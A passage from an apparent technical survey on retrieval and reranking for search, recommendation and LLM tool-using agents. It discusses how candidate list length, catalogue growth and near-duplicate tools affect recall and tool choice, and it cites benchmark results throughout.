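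Even a low error rate matters when the list is long. Suppose a reranker scores one in 200 irrelevant documents above the right one. In a list of 100, an average of about 0.5 documents will outrank the right one, so it will usually stay near the top. In a list of 5,000, about 25 will outrank it, pushing it out of the top ten. Jacob and colleagues suspect that rerankers make such errors because they see too few irrelevant documents in training. They cite one project that trained its embedding model with 16,384 random wrong documents at a time and its reranker with only four.

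General language models that compare documents with each other seem to handle longer lists better. In the same study, GPT-4o mini ranked documents in overlapping groups of 20, and its results kept improving up to 1,000 documents, the longest list tested. Newer models have also gained from longer lists, at least up to 100 documents. In *Compute Allocation for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval Agents* (2026), increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 100 raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's NDCG@10 from 33 to 40. NDCG@10 is a score out of 100 that is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top.

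But stronger models have not removed the trade-off. *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking* (2026) compared rerankers in three areas of recommendation, using candidate sets of four sizes. GPT-6 Sol scored highest in all 12 settings, but larger sets generally made rerankers less accurate. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) found that a research agent's answers improved as its reranker received more documents, up to around 30 on one set of questions and 40 on another, then levelled off or got worse.

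These results are consistent if the best length depends on where the relevant documents rank. When many of them rank just below the cutoff, a longer list recovers more relevant documents than the reranker loses. Once the list includes most of them, nearly all the additional documents are irrelevant. The best length therefore differs between requests. Huo (2026), in *Optimal Re-Ranking Depth*, calculated that a system that knew the best length for each request in a standard set of web searches could rerank a fifth as many documents on average and still improve its results by more than 7%. A real system has to predict the length. Huo's best predictor, which has a language model judge the quality of the first ten results, cut the average length by up to two-thirds without making the results worse. Similar methods exist for choosing how many tools to put on a shortlist.

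### Changing only the retriever

Research agents, which answer hard questions by searching repeatedly, can be used to test directly how much the first stage matters. When they search the live web, it is hard to tell whether a failure comes from the agent or the search engine. For *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) therefore built a fixed collection of 100,195 documents for 830 hard questions. Human annotators checked that the collection contained the evidence for every answer, and the team added similar but unhelpful documents.

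Each search returned five documents, cut to about the first 512 tokens. The team then replaced BM25 with an embedding retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and left the agents unchanged.

| Agent | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with Qwen3 | Searches per question with BM25 | Searches per question with Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 23.2 | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 25.9 | 24.0 |
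| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 10.4 | 8.7 |

The better retriever more than doubled the accuracy of the two weaker agents, and all four agents needed fewer searches with it. When GPT-4.1 received all the evidence directly, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. GPT-5, the stronger model, scored well below that when it searched with the better retriever.

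The retriever explains only part of the gap between 35.4% and 93.5%. Cutting the documents short also removed evidence, and GPT-4.1's score rose to 43.6% when it could open full documents. Results also depend on how well the agent searches. Qwen3-32B, an open model, answered 83% of the questions when it had the evidence but only 10% when it had to search with the better retriever. It averaged fewer than one search per question. Training an agent like this to keep searching would help more than giving it a better retriever.

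In *Rerank Before You Reason*, Sharifymoghaddam and Lin (2026) used the same documents and the same Qwen3 retriever but added a reranker. The retriever fetched 10, 20 or 50 documents and the reranker ordered them. The agent still received only the top five, so it did not have to deal with the extra wrong documents. With 50 documents, the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, rose from 51.2% to 63.4%. Accuracy improved at every step up to 50, so more documents had not yet begun to hurt the reranker.

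Reranking was also a better use of computing time than longer reasoning. With medium reasoning and 50 documents reranked, the agent reached 58.0% in 60 seconds per question, compared with 51.2% in 185 seconds with high reasoning and no reranking.

A separate test in the same study shows how the first stage limits reranking. When the team searched once with the original question and reranked only ten documents, every reranker had a recall@10 of 20.8%, the same as the retriever. With 50 documents to choose from, the best reranker reached 34.4%.

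### Training the stages together

Better retrievers and longer lists help, but they don't train the first stage to supply what the later stage needs. One simple fix is to give the reranker more information about the first stage. The Zalando reranker learned from each candidate's position in the first stage's list as well as from the product itself. This raised recall@20 for clicks on the similar-products row from 81.1% to 83.8%, and clicks also increased in an online test.

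But the same study shows how much a weak first stage limits a reranker. On a public dataset of shopping sessions, a neural recommender called STAMP found the next item in 69.8% of sessions when it could choose from the whole catalogue. A reranker that read sessions the same way, but had to choose from 100 candidates supplied by the simple method, found it in 55.9%.

Hron and colleagues tried to fix the first stage itself by having the nominators learn together which items each should handle. They used a *mixture of experts*, in which a small model called a *gate* sets how much each nominator contributes to the system's prediction for each combination of user and item. Training adjusts the gate and the nominators at the same time. If one nominator is already good at predicting the reward for shoes, the gate gives it more weight on shoes, and the others can use their limited capacity on other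 products.

On the Amazon data, this method usually gave better precision and recall in the top five than assigning items to nominators at random. It sometimes did worse when there were only 100 training examples per item or when the models had many parameters. Random assignment is a weak baseline, so the experiment does not show how the method compares with pools designed by an expert. The method also leaves the final ranker out of the training.

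Including the ranker would mean training both stages on whether a good item reaches the user. If the first stage passes an item on with probability *p* and the ranker then picks it with probability *q*, the item reaches the user with probability *p* × *q*. Raising *p* by one point raises this probability by *q* points, so the first stage learns most from items that the ranker would pick. But *q* depends on the other candidates. With ten nominators and 100 items in each pool, there are 10²⁰ possible candidate sets, so a training program can only sample a few of them. The mixture of experts avoids this problem by adding up ten predictions instead.

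A *generative recommender* replaces the separate stages with one model. Each item has a short code, and similar items have codes that begin the same way. The model reads a user's history and writes the code of an item to recommend, one symbol at a time. The Chinese video company Kuaishou built its OneRec system this way. Because one model makes the whole choice, no separate nominator can learn to nominate the wrong items. However, Fan and colleagues count generation with language models among the methods that are often too slow and expensive for services with limited computing resources.

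A generative recommender can still drop the right item early. It cannot generate every item's code, so at each step it usually keeps only the most likely partial codes. If it keeps 100 and the right item's first symbol ranks 101st, it discards that item and every other item whose code starts with that symbol. It also learns from the same incomplete logs, so it has no more information about the second lamp than the two-stage system did.

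## What happens as the catalogue grows

A company might launch its assistant with 500 tools and have 2,000 a few years later. If the retriever still returns ten, four times as many tools now compete for the same ten places.

### A simple model

Suppose each request has one right item, and each of the *N* − 1 wrong items outscores it with probability *p*, independently of the others. The right item makes the candidate set if at most *k* − 1 wrong items outscore it. The number that do so follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin, so

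recall@k = P(Binomial(N − 1, p) ≤ k − 1)

On average, (*N* − 1)*p* wrong items outscore the right one. With *p* = 0.005, that is about 2.5 items in a catalogue of 500, 10 in a catalogue of 2,000 and 25 in a catalogue of 5,000. A shortlist of ten therefore includes the right item almost 100% of the time at 500, about 46% at 2,000 and under 0.1% at 5,000. The early decline is easy to miss because recall is still 97% at 1,000.

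*The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2020) uses the same reasoning for *k* = 1. The chance that at least one wrong document beats the right one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1), which approaches 100% as *N* grows.

### Why measured curves fall more gently

Real systems do not collapse this suddenly, mainly because *p* differs between requests. A request that names its tool leaves few serious competitors, while a vague one may leave hundreds. The table compares two catalogues in which *p* averages 0.005. In the last column, *p* is 0.0002 for a third of the requests, 0.002 for another third and 0.0128 for the rest.

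| Catalogue size | Recall@10, same *p* for all requests | Recall@10, three values of *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | almost 100% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 46% | 66% |
| 5,000 | under 0.1% | 49% |
| 20,000 | 0% | 33% |
| 50,000 | 0% | 15% |

The hardest requests fail early and the easiest keep working for a long time, so the average falls slowly. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) allows for this variation by drawing the right tool's score from a distribution. It proves a theorem that the right tool's chance of ranking first falls with every tool added, provided that wrong tools can sometimes score as high as the right one. The theorem doesn't give the rate of decline.

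Reimers and Gurevych measured how quickly text search gets worse as the index grows. They started with the 7,433 relevant passages for a set of MS MARCO questions and added random passages until the index held all 8.8 million. A relevant passage scored 100 points if it ranked first, 50 if second, 33 if third, and nothing if below tenth. The best embedding model's average fell from 91 points with 10,000 passages to 29 with 8.8 million. BM25's average fell from 80 to 18.

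Some of that decline may not be real. Annotators had usually marked only one passage per question as relevant, so some of the passages that outranked it probably answered the question too. To rule this out, Reimers and Gurevych filled an index with random strings of letters, which cannot answer anything. Their best model ranked a random string above the right passage for 2.1% of questions when the index held 100,000 strings, and for 7.0% when it held 100 million. If *p* had been the same for every question, the failure rate would have risen from 2.1% to practically 100%. The smaller rise suggests that random strings are likely to outrank the right passage for only a small group of questions. BM25 never ranked a random string above the right passage.

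A recent test with tools produced a similarly gradual curve. In *Plan or Retrieve First?*, Zhang, Surana and colleagues (2026) searched a collection of 46,984 functions from online services. They kept the requests, the embedding model and *k* = 5 the same and changed only the number of wrong functions. On requests that used a single service, recall fell from 65% with 1,000 functions to 54% with 5,000, 43% with 20,000 and 38% with all of them. It fell by roughly five points each time the catalogue doubled. These figures are low partly because requests needed about five functions on average, and some needed more than the five that could be retrieved.

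### Near-duplicates matter more than numbers

The model treats all wrong items alike, but a new item harms a request only if it can outscore the right one. Suppose the company adds 1,000 tools for building maintenance, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of outscoring the refund tool. Together, they would push the refund tool down by an average of 0.1 places. Ten new finance tools, each with an even chance of outscoring it, would push it down by an average of five places.

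Near-duplicates also tend to get similar scores, so if one wrong tool outscores the right one, its close copies probably do too, and ten copies can fill a shortlist of ten. The model's assumption of independence rules this out, so it can underestimate the risk for a request that falls near such a cluster.

Adding tools to a catalogue can have little effect on retrieval. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) tested catalogues of 20, 50 and 100 tools, built for each request from the right tool and its hardest distractors. An embedding retriever ranked the right tool first about 59% of the time at all three sizes, because the strongest competitors were already among the first 20 tools and the other 80 were weaker.

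Similar items also make the downstream model's choice harder. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) gave a model the right tool and up to four distractors. The table shows how often the model chose correctly.

| Tools to choose from | Random distractors | Most similar distractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| 2 | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| 5 | 93.5% | 69.75% |

One similar distractor did more damage than four random ones.

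Stronger models may cope better, though some of the evidence is indirect. *ToolMATH* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave models mathematics problems and tools for solving them. Adding five distractors from the same branch of mathematics left GPT-5's accuracy at 99.2%, but GPT-5 used a tool on only about 5% of the problems, so the distractors could rarely have misled it. Claude 4.6 used tools on about two-thirds of the problems. When it did, its accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.5%.

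Similarity can even help. In *CreativityBench* (2026), models had to find an unusual use for an object, and they did better when the distractors had similar uses to the right object. The similar objects may have hinted at what kind of property to look for. Such hints are probably less useful to an ordinary tool assistant, because users usually state what they need.

Some near-duplicates work just as well as the tool a test marks as correct. When *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* (2026) gave eight retrievers credit for finding such equivalents, their NDCG@10 scores rose by an average of 6.5 points. Part of the decline measured in large catalogues may therefore come from tests that count a good substitute as an error.

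### Missing, or present but not chosen

A growing catalogue can lower both *R* and *a* in the success formula. The right item may drop out of the candidate set, or it may stay there while the downstream model picks something else. Many tests report only the combined result, which isn't enough to tell which stage got worse. In *ToolSearcher* (2026), for example, the share of selected tools that were right fell from 52% to 41% with plain retrieval when the library grew from 4,000 to 8,000 tools.

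An often-cited test in *RAG-MCP* (Gan and Sun, 2025) has the same problem. It concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools through programs called *servers*, each of which offers a group of tools. Gan and Sun gave a model 20 web-search tasks, with one suitable server hidden among wrong ones in pools of 1 to 11,100 servers. The model succeeded more than 90% of the time when the right server was in the first 30 positions. Results were mixed from positions 31 to 70, and the model mostly failed beyond about position 100.

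The paper says the model had all the server descriptions in its prompt, yet it attributes the failures to imprecise retrieval. The long prompt could equally have caused them. The test also covered only one kind of task, and the registry had about 4,400 servers, so the largest pools presumably contained repeats. The test is weak evidence for any general limit of 30 or 100 tools.

In the second experiment, a retriever passed the model only the server it ranked highest. The model got the right server 43% of the time, compared with 14% when it had to choose from the full list. With only one candidate, the retriever made the whole choice, so it was wrong more than half the time.

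Maldonado Cárdenas, Astudillo and da Fonseca (2026), in *SSR*, measured the stages separately. They used web passages as stand-ins for AI agent descriptions and had GPT-4o mini choose one from up to 20 of them. The table shows their results with BM25 as the first stage.

| Catalogue size | Right item in candidate set (*R*) | Chosen when present (*a*) | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98.0% | 100% | 98.0% |
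| 500 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| 1,000 | 98.0% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| 5,000 | 97.0% | 92.3% | 89.5% |

Most of the loss came from the choice among candidates, partly because the candidate set grew too. BM25 returned only passages that shared a word with the request, about 4 on average in the smallest catalogue and 19 in the largest. The wrong passages were also a general mix, so few of them competed closely for the top 20 places. A catalogue of real agents with overlapping skills would probably lose more at the first stage.

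Gillespie and Perry (2026), in *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing*, studied a deployed workplace assistant in versions with 51 to 584 tools. They scored GPT-5.4 by F1, which combines the share of chosen tools that are right with the share of right tools chosen. With a shortlist of 20 tools, the score fell from 64.7 to 52.5 as the catalogue grew. They then built a shortlist that always contained every right tool and filled the rest with random tools. The score still fell, from 79.0 to 68.8, so better retrieval could not have removed the whole decline.

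Gillespie and Perry call the 16-point difference between the real and ideal shortlists at full size the "retrieval gap". Missing tools explain only part of it. The real shortlist missed the right tools for about 9% of requests, and this share stayed stable as the catalogue grew. The real shortlist also contained wrong tools that resembled the right ones, and these are harder to reject than random tools.

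The catalogue had many equivalent tools, such as two email services. As it grew, the average number of right tools per request doubled from 1.6 to 3.2, which made it easier for the shortlist to include at least one but harder for the model to name them all. With the real shortlist, the share of chosen tools that were right fell only from 73.7% to 72.5%. Much of the fall in the score therefore came from leaving out valid alternatives, which matters less to a user who needs only one tool.

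### How a working system decays

A tool assistant can pass every test at launch and later get worse without any change to its code. In the simple model, a team that tests a shortlist of ten on 500 tools would measure a recall of almost 100%. If other teams then add 1,500 tools and the shortlist stays at ten, recall falls to 46%. Running the old tests against a saved copy of the original catalogue would still give almost 100%.

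Similarity scores can be falsely reassuring as the catalogue grows. With a fixed embedding model and exact search, adding items can raise the tenth-highest score for a request but never lower it. The shortlist may therefore appear to match requests better even as the right tools drop out of it.

Which retriever performs better can also change as the catalogue grows. One of the embedding models that Reimers and Gurevych tested beat BM25 by 42 points to 40 with a million passages, but scored slightly lower than BM25 with 8.8 million. They warn that results from a small index do not carry over to a large one.

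### Longer shortlists

Raising *k* as *N* grows can maintain recall, but the shortlist has to grow almost as fast as the catalogue, and a longer list can lower *a*. In the simple model with *p* = 0.005, keeping recall at 95% requires a shortlist of 16 for 2,000 tools, 34 for 5,000 and nearly 120 for 20,000.

When *p* varies, the extra places help less, because the remaining misses are mostly hard requests. With all 46,984 functions, Zhang and colleagues raised recall from 37% to 52% by returning 20 functions instead of five, which is about the recall they got by returning five from 5,000. On 1,000 further requests to a catalogue of 5,000, Maldonado Cárdenas and colleagues gained only 1.8 points by raising the limit from 20 to 50, while the average list grew from 18 candidates to 41. The workplace assistant's final score stopped improving at about ten tools.

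A system can also choose *k* separately for each request. Repantis and colleagues trained a small program to go down the ranking and decide when to stop. In a catalogue of 370 functions, its lists averaged seven candidates and included the right function for 90.3% of requests, compared with 90.8% for a fixed list of 50. On another benchmark, however, its lists included the right option for 61.9% of requests, compared with 64.7% for a fixed list of five. The program stopped too early on some requests for which a fixed list would have included the right option.

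### Merging tools and rewriting descriptions

Merging duplicates frees places on the shortlist. If every tool exists in four versions that score almost the same, a shortlist of ten may contain only three different tools. Merging the versions would let the list hold ten different tools.

Two tools with nearly identical descriptions may not be interchangeable. One email tool may have access to the user's work account and another to a private one. If the catalogue merges them into one entry and keeps only the first, the model can't reach the second. Merging is safer if the entry keeps both and the system picks between them later, but that adds a step where it can pick the wrong one.

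Clearer descriptions can lower *p* by separating the right tool from its neighbours. In Gillespie and Perry's tests, however, adding examples, tags and fuller descriptions improved the choice of individual tools by less than one point. *Folding Pooled Usage Examples into the Tool Index* (2026) found that adding past requests to tools' searchable text made the retriever less likely to find tools that nobody had used yet. A tool with many examples can match many wordings, so it can outrank a new tool that has only its description.

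Another option is to rewrite the request. Zhang and colleagues had a language model invent descriptions of the tools it would need, then searched for real tools that resembled them. With the full catalogue, this raised recall from 14% to 19% on requests that combined several services, but lowered it from 38% to 30% on requests that used one. The invented descriptions often left out a product name that would have identified the right tool. Recall fell as the catalogue grew, with or without the rewriting.

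### Searching by category first

A system can avoid comparing a request with the whole catalogue by first choosing a category and then searching only the tools in it. Fei, Zheng and Feng (2025), in *MCP-Zero*, built a system of this kind:

1. The agent writes a short note naming the type of server and the operation it needs.
2. The system compares the first part of the note with the descriptions of all servers and keeps the best matches.
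3. It ranks the tools on those servers by how well both the server and the tool match the note.

Their collection has 2,797 tools on 308 servers, an average of about nine per server, so few tools compete in the last step.

The category step is an additional first stage, however, and it can drop the right tool before the tool search begins:

recall = P(right category kept) × P(right tool found, given the right category)

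Suppose 2,000 tools are spread evenly over 40 categories. With *p* = 0.005, a search among 50 tools would almost always put the right one in the top ten, so overall recall would roughly equal the accuracy of the category step. If that step is right 83% of the time, the two-step search does much better than a search of the whole catalogue with 46% recall, but worse than one with 95% recall. This example probably overstates how well the second step works, because tools in the same category resemble each other, which would raise *p*.

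When Gillespie and Perry had a language model choose apps before choosing a tool from them, the right app was among its choices 83% of the time. The model picked only 1.2 apps per request on average, even though its instructions encouraged it to include more. The final score was 47.9, compared with 52.5 when an embedding search ranked all the tools directly.

Requests that need several tools are harder still, because the tools may be in different categories, as in the refund example. *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents* (Zhang, 2026) compared several designs on 345 requests to a catalogue of 456 functions. Most requests needed six or more functions, and each design could return up to 16.

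| Design | Requests with every needed function returned | Missing functions ranked 17 to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding search of the whole catalogue | 2.0% | 24% |
| Retriever trained on 90 similar requests | 32.8% | 58% |
| Server first, then tool (MCP-Zero's method) | 0% | 0% |
| Language model exploring the categories | 30.1% | 11% |

MCP-Zero's method did badly partly because its lists never had more than 12 functions and the agent usually wrote only one note per request. In the original design, the agent can write more notes as it works.

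The last column shows how much a longer list could help. More than half of the functions that the trained retriever missed were just below the cutoff, so raising *k* to 50 would recover them. It would recover few or none of the functions that the two category methods missed, because those methods had never opened the right category or had stopped searching too soon. The language model that explored the categories usually found the function named in the request but not the ones that supplied its inputs. Without any training examples, it did about as well as the trained retriever, but it took a median of 31 model calls and about five minutes per request.

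## Agents that choose tools from a shortlist

A tool call is the result of several steps, and the right tool can be lost at most of them:

1. Before any request arrives, the system indexes the catalogue. Each tool has a definition that gives its name, what it does and the inputs it needs. The system stores the definition's words for keyword search, computes an embedding, or does both.
2. When a request comes in, the system searches with the user's own words, or the agent first writes a description of the tool it needs.
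3. The retriever scores the tools against that text. A reranker may then reorder the best ones.
4. The software copies the definitions of the top *k* tools into the model's prompt.
5. The model picks a tool and writes a call, which contains the tool's name and a value for each input.
6. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt. The model then answers, calls another tool or searches again.

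### Where agents lose the tool

In *LiveMCPBench*, Mo, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted agents' failures by the step that caused them. They gave 12 models 95 everyday tasks and a catalogue of 527 tools on 70 servers. Agents could search more than once, and each search returned five tools. Human annotators read the failed runs of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and assigned one cause to each.

In nearly half of these failures, the agent asked for a suitable tool and the retriever did not return it. For example, a search for a tool to convert a YouTube video to MP3 can miss a downloader whose description mentions extracting audio tracks. Other failures came from poor queries. An agent that had to summarise the news and save it as a PDF might search for one tool that does both, when the catalogue has separate tools for news and for PDFs. In the remaining cases, the agent called the right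 tool with the wrong inputs, or something else broke, such as the network connection.

Mo and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. That may be true of the two Claude models, although the estimate for them rests on only 48 failures in 190 runs. It is less convincing for the other models. All 12 models used the same retriever, yet Sonnet 4 completed 79% of the tasks while most of the others completed 30% to 50%. Sonnet 4 searched about three times per task and used 2.7 tools on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro searched 1.4 times, used one tool and completed 41% of the tasks.

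Sonnet 4 completed 79% of tasks when each search returned five tools, up from 64% with one tool, but returning ten brought no further improvement. The team thinks the extra five tools were rarely useful. Another possibility is that some were useful, but the longer list made choosing harder.

### Tools compared with documents

Retrievers that work well on documents do worse on tools. *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ToolRet, a benchmark of 7,615 requests and 43,215 tools drawn from more than 30 datasets. Models that scored higher on a standard document benchmark also tended to score higher on ToolRet, but their ToolRet scores were lower than their document scores. The best retriever, NV-Embed-v1, found between 39% and 46% of the needed tools in its top ten results, depending on the type of tool. It found every needed tool for only 32% of requests.

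Retrievers miss the right tool partly because users describe their situation rather than the function they need, so requests share few words with tool definitions. On a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1, ToolRet's requests and their right tools score 0.06, compared with 0.27 for the document benchmark. The retrievers were also trained mostly on documents.

The table shows completeness in the top ten, in percent. The two rerankers reordered the tools that NV-Embed-v1 had found.

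| Method | Request only | Request plus a written instruction |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 22.2 | 39.0 |
| NV-Embed-v1 | 32.1 | 43.4 |
| NV-Embed-v1, then MonoT5 | 28.1 | 33.5 |
| NV-Embed-v1, then the best reranker | 34.1 | 48.9 |

MonoT5, a reranker trained on web searches, made the results worse. The instructions helped every method in the table, but a real system could not count on gains this large, because GPT-4o was shown the right tools when it wrote the instructions. An instruction such as "retrieve tools that process audio inputs" adds wording that the user left out, which may be why BM25 gained so much.

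Poor retrieval also lowered the agents' success. GPT-3.5 passed 62.0% of one set of tasks when annotators picked its tools and 50.6% when a retriever did. When Shi and colleagues trained retrievers on more than 200,000 tool requests, the agents' pass rates rose by 10% to 20%.

ToolRet probably makes retrievers look somewhat worse than they are, because it merges many catalogues but credits only the tools that each original dataset marked as correct. Shi and colleagues reply that similar tools often differ in ways that matter. For instance, a search tool with a language setting suits a request for news in Chinese better than one without. But *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* found that on another benchmark, 30% to 47% of the apparent gain from training a retriever disappeared once equivalent tools counted as correct. Some of the apparent progress may therefore come from retrievers learning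 which of several good tools a dataset marks as correct.

### Measuring a shortlist against chance

Recall never falls when a shortlist gets longer, so recall alone always favours the longest list. Repantis and colleagues instead compare the retriever with a random draw of the same length. Their measure, *Bits-over-Random*, is

BoR = log₂(observed success / random success)

Success means that at least one right tool is on the list. If a catalogue of *N* tools contains *R* right ones, a random list of *k* tools succeeds with probability

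1 − C(N − R, k) / C(N, k)

which is simply *k*/*N* when there is one right tool. Suppose the right tool is among the first ten of 2,000 for 80% of requests. A random list would include it 0.5% of the time, so the retriever does 160 times as well as chance, or 7.3 bits. If a list of 100 raises success to 90%, the random rate rises to 5% and the score falls to 4.2 bits. Once success stops improving, each doubling of the list costs about one bit.

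The team used this measure to train the program that chooses each shortlist's length. If the right tool is on the list when the program stops, the reward is −log₂ of the random success rate. Otherwise, the reward is zero. The program therefore gets a larger reward for finding the tool with a shorter list.

The team tested the program on ToolBench, which has 3,251 tools. For each request, the retriever ranked 50 tools, which always included the right one and its closest competitors. The table compares the program with a fixed shortlist of five.

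| Rank of the right tool | Requests | Covered by fixed list of five | Covered by adaptive list | Average adaptive length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 272 | 100% | 100% | 2.5 |
| 2nd to 5th | 116 | 100% | 74.4% | 4.8 |
| 6th to 20th | 76 | 0% | 16.7% | 5.7 |
| 21st or lower | 136 | 0% | 0.2% | 6.9 |
| All | 600 | 64.7% | 61.9% | 4.4 |

The fixed list misses every request whose correct tool ranks sixth or lower. The adaptive list covered about 13 of those requests but missed about 30 that the fixed list covered, and it was only slightly shorter on average. A fixed list of 20 tools covered 77.3% of requests. The program did adjust to harder requests, but this did not improve coverage on this benchmark.

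It also depends on having a useful retriever. On another benchmark with candidate sets of 100 tools, the program stopped after an average of 2.3 tools when an embedding model ranked them, and after an average of 81 when BM25 did. BM25 ranked the right tool first only a third of the time.

### Does a shorter list lead to better choices?

Repantis and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose one tool from each shortlist, using 120 requests to a catalogue of 370 functions. When the right tool was on the list, the model chose it 93.1% of the time from adaptive lists, which averaged 2.2 tools, and 87.1% of the time from lists of five.

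These percentages cover different sets of requests, because the adaptive list included the right tool less often. In the terms of the success formula:

| Shortlist | Right tool on list (*R*) | Chosen when present (*a*) | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| Fixed, five tools | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |
| Fixed, one tool | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |

The fixed list of five had the highest overall success. The difference between the first two rows came mainly from 23 requests whose right tool ranked second to fifth. The fixed list included the right tool for all 23, and the model chose it for 14. The adaptive list included it for about 14, and the model chose it for about 11. When the right tool was on the list, the model chose it at a higher rate with the adaptive list, but it made fewer correct choices overall because that list left out the right tool more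 often. For the 78 requests whose right tool ranked first, both lists always included it, and the model did almost equally well with either (96.2% and 94.9%).

### When near-perfect success means little

A retriever can succeed on almost every request while doing little better than chance. *The 99% Success Paradox* (Repantis, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example with 11,314 newsgroup posts on 20 topics. Every post on the same topic as the query counted as relevant, about 572 per query. With lists of 100 posts, BM25 and a neural retriever both found at least one relevant post every time. A random list of 100 would do so about 99% of the time, so both retrievers scored only 0.01 bits for improvement over chance.

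As a rule of thumb, the paper multiplies the length of the list by the number of relevant items and divides by the size of the catalogue. When the result is around 3, a random list succeeds about 95% of the time, and when it is 5, about 99%. Small tool catalogues can easily reach this range. If five of an agent's 50 tools could handle a request, a random list of 30 would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time, so reporting 99% success for such a list shows almost nothing about the retriever.

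However, Bits-over-Random can hide important differences between retrievers. In a search of 8.8 million web passages, BM25 found the relevant passage in its first 1,000 results 85.7% of the time, and a stronger retriever did so 98.7% of the time. BM25 missed 11 times as many passages, yet their Bits-over-Random scores differed by only 0.2 bits. The measure is more useful for judging whether a list is too long than for measuring how much a retriever missed.

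### Requests that need several tools

Counting a shortlist as successful when it contains one right tool also overstates performance if the agent needs four. If the retriever finds each needed tool with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it finds all four 66% of the time (0.9⁴) and all five tools in the refund chain 59% of the time. To find all four for 90% of requests, it would have to find each tool 97.4% of the time.

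Zhang measured this effect on ToolRet by grouping requests by the number of tools they need. The table shows top-ten results for bge-base, a common embedding model. The last column shows what completeness would be, given the model's recall, if misses were independent. This calculation assumes that requests in the last group need exactly four tools.

| Tools needed | Requests | Recall | Completeness | If misses were independent |
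|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,402 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1,937 | 61% | 43% | 37% |
| 3 | 1,089 | 47% | 17% | 10% |
| 4 or more | 533 | 46% | 13% | 4% |

Real completeness is higher than the last column because misses tend to occur together. A retriever may find all the tools for one request and none for another. (The scores are higher than in the original ToolRet tests partly because each request searched only the tools from its own dataset.)

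More than half of ToolRet's requests need a single tool, so the retriever with the best overall average can be the worse choice for requests that need more. The embedding model completed 67% of single-tool requests, compared with 64% for COLT, a retriever trained on tool requests. When a request needed two tools, COLT completed 53% and the embedding model 43%.

Recall can also rise sharply with little gain in completeness. On Zhang's 345 requests for everyday apps, having a language model split each request into parts before searching raised recall from 19% to 42%, but completeness only from 2.0% to 3.5%.

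Zhang tested how much a complete shortlist matters by giving an agent 60 of the app tasks, each with a shortlist of 16 functions from COLT, the most successful design on these requests. The shortlist contained every function the agent needed for 21 tasks, and the agent succeeded on all of them. It succeeded on only 2 of the other 39. Some of those 39 were harder, but the agent succeeded on 26 of them when it received exactly the functions it needed, so the missing functions account for most of the failures. The agent took a median of 32 steps with the retrieved shortlists, compared with 19 when it had the right functions.

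Builders can make shortlists more complete in different ways, each with a drawback. COLT needs labelled requests for the same catalogue, which a company that has just added a set of tools may not have. The language model that explored the catalogue by category needs no labelled requests but is slow. In Zhang's second test, with 103 tasks and 257 tools, 58% of COLT's shortlists were complete, compared with 40% for the exploring model and 27% for a plain embedding search. But on the tasks that spanned three servers, 28% of the exploring model's shortlists were complete, compared with 17% of COLT's.

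### Searching again during the task

An agent can search for more tools partway through a task. In the refund case, the request mentions a shipment and a customer but not a return audit number. Once the agent has that number, it can search for a tool that turns the number into a refund transaction. It can also word the search more like a tool definition than a customer's question.

Fei and colleagues used MCP-Zero to test how much better wording improves searches of a catalogue of 48 tools. Searching with the user's words put the right tool first 72% of the time, compared with 95% to 97%, depending on the model, when the agent wrote the search itself. In longer conversations, the user's words found the right tool 65% of the time and the agent's found it 90% to 95% of the time. These searches were easy, though, because the catalogue was so small.

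Mazhar and colleagues tried repeated search on a harder problem, the retail tasks that include the refund case. Their system, BRIA, has the agent describe each missing capability by its goal, available inputs, required output and subject area. When several tools or data sources look plausible, BRIA tries each one in a separate branch, and the agent keeps only the results it finds useful. The table shows the percentage of 75 tasks that the agents completed.

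| Tools available to the agent | GPT-6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 from one search | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 from one search | 18.7 | 30.7 | 22.7 |
| Repeated search, MCP-Zero | 18.7 | 37.3 | 32.0 |
| Repeated search, BRIA | 22.7 | 37.3 | 38.7 |
| Only the needed tools | 76.0 | 100 | 100 |

Searching again made many tasks possible that were impossible with a single list of 50 tools. BRIA had a small advantage over MCP-Zero with all but one model, and it used less than half as many input tokens. MCP-Zero was set to search the whole catalogue directly, without choosing servers first. Two other systems that search repeatedly, FitText and ToolGate, did worse than a single list of 500 tools, and both often used up their allowance of searches.

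Even with repeated search, most chains stayed incomplete. On the full set of 327 tasks, BRIA found 57% of the needed tools and had a complete chain in view for 83 tasks, while MCP-Zero found 44% and had a complete chain in view for 68. Without a complete chain in view, no method succeeded on more than 12% of tasks.

If the agent repeats a search, BRIA leaves out the tools it has already returned and supplies the next best ones. This seems to help, as GPT-6 Luna's success rate fell from 22.7% to 16.0% without it, a difference of five tasks.

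### Using the results of earlier steps

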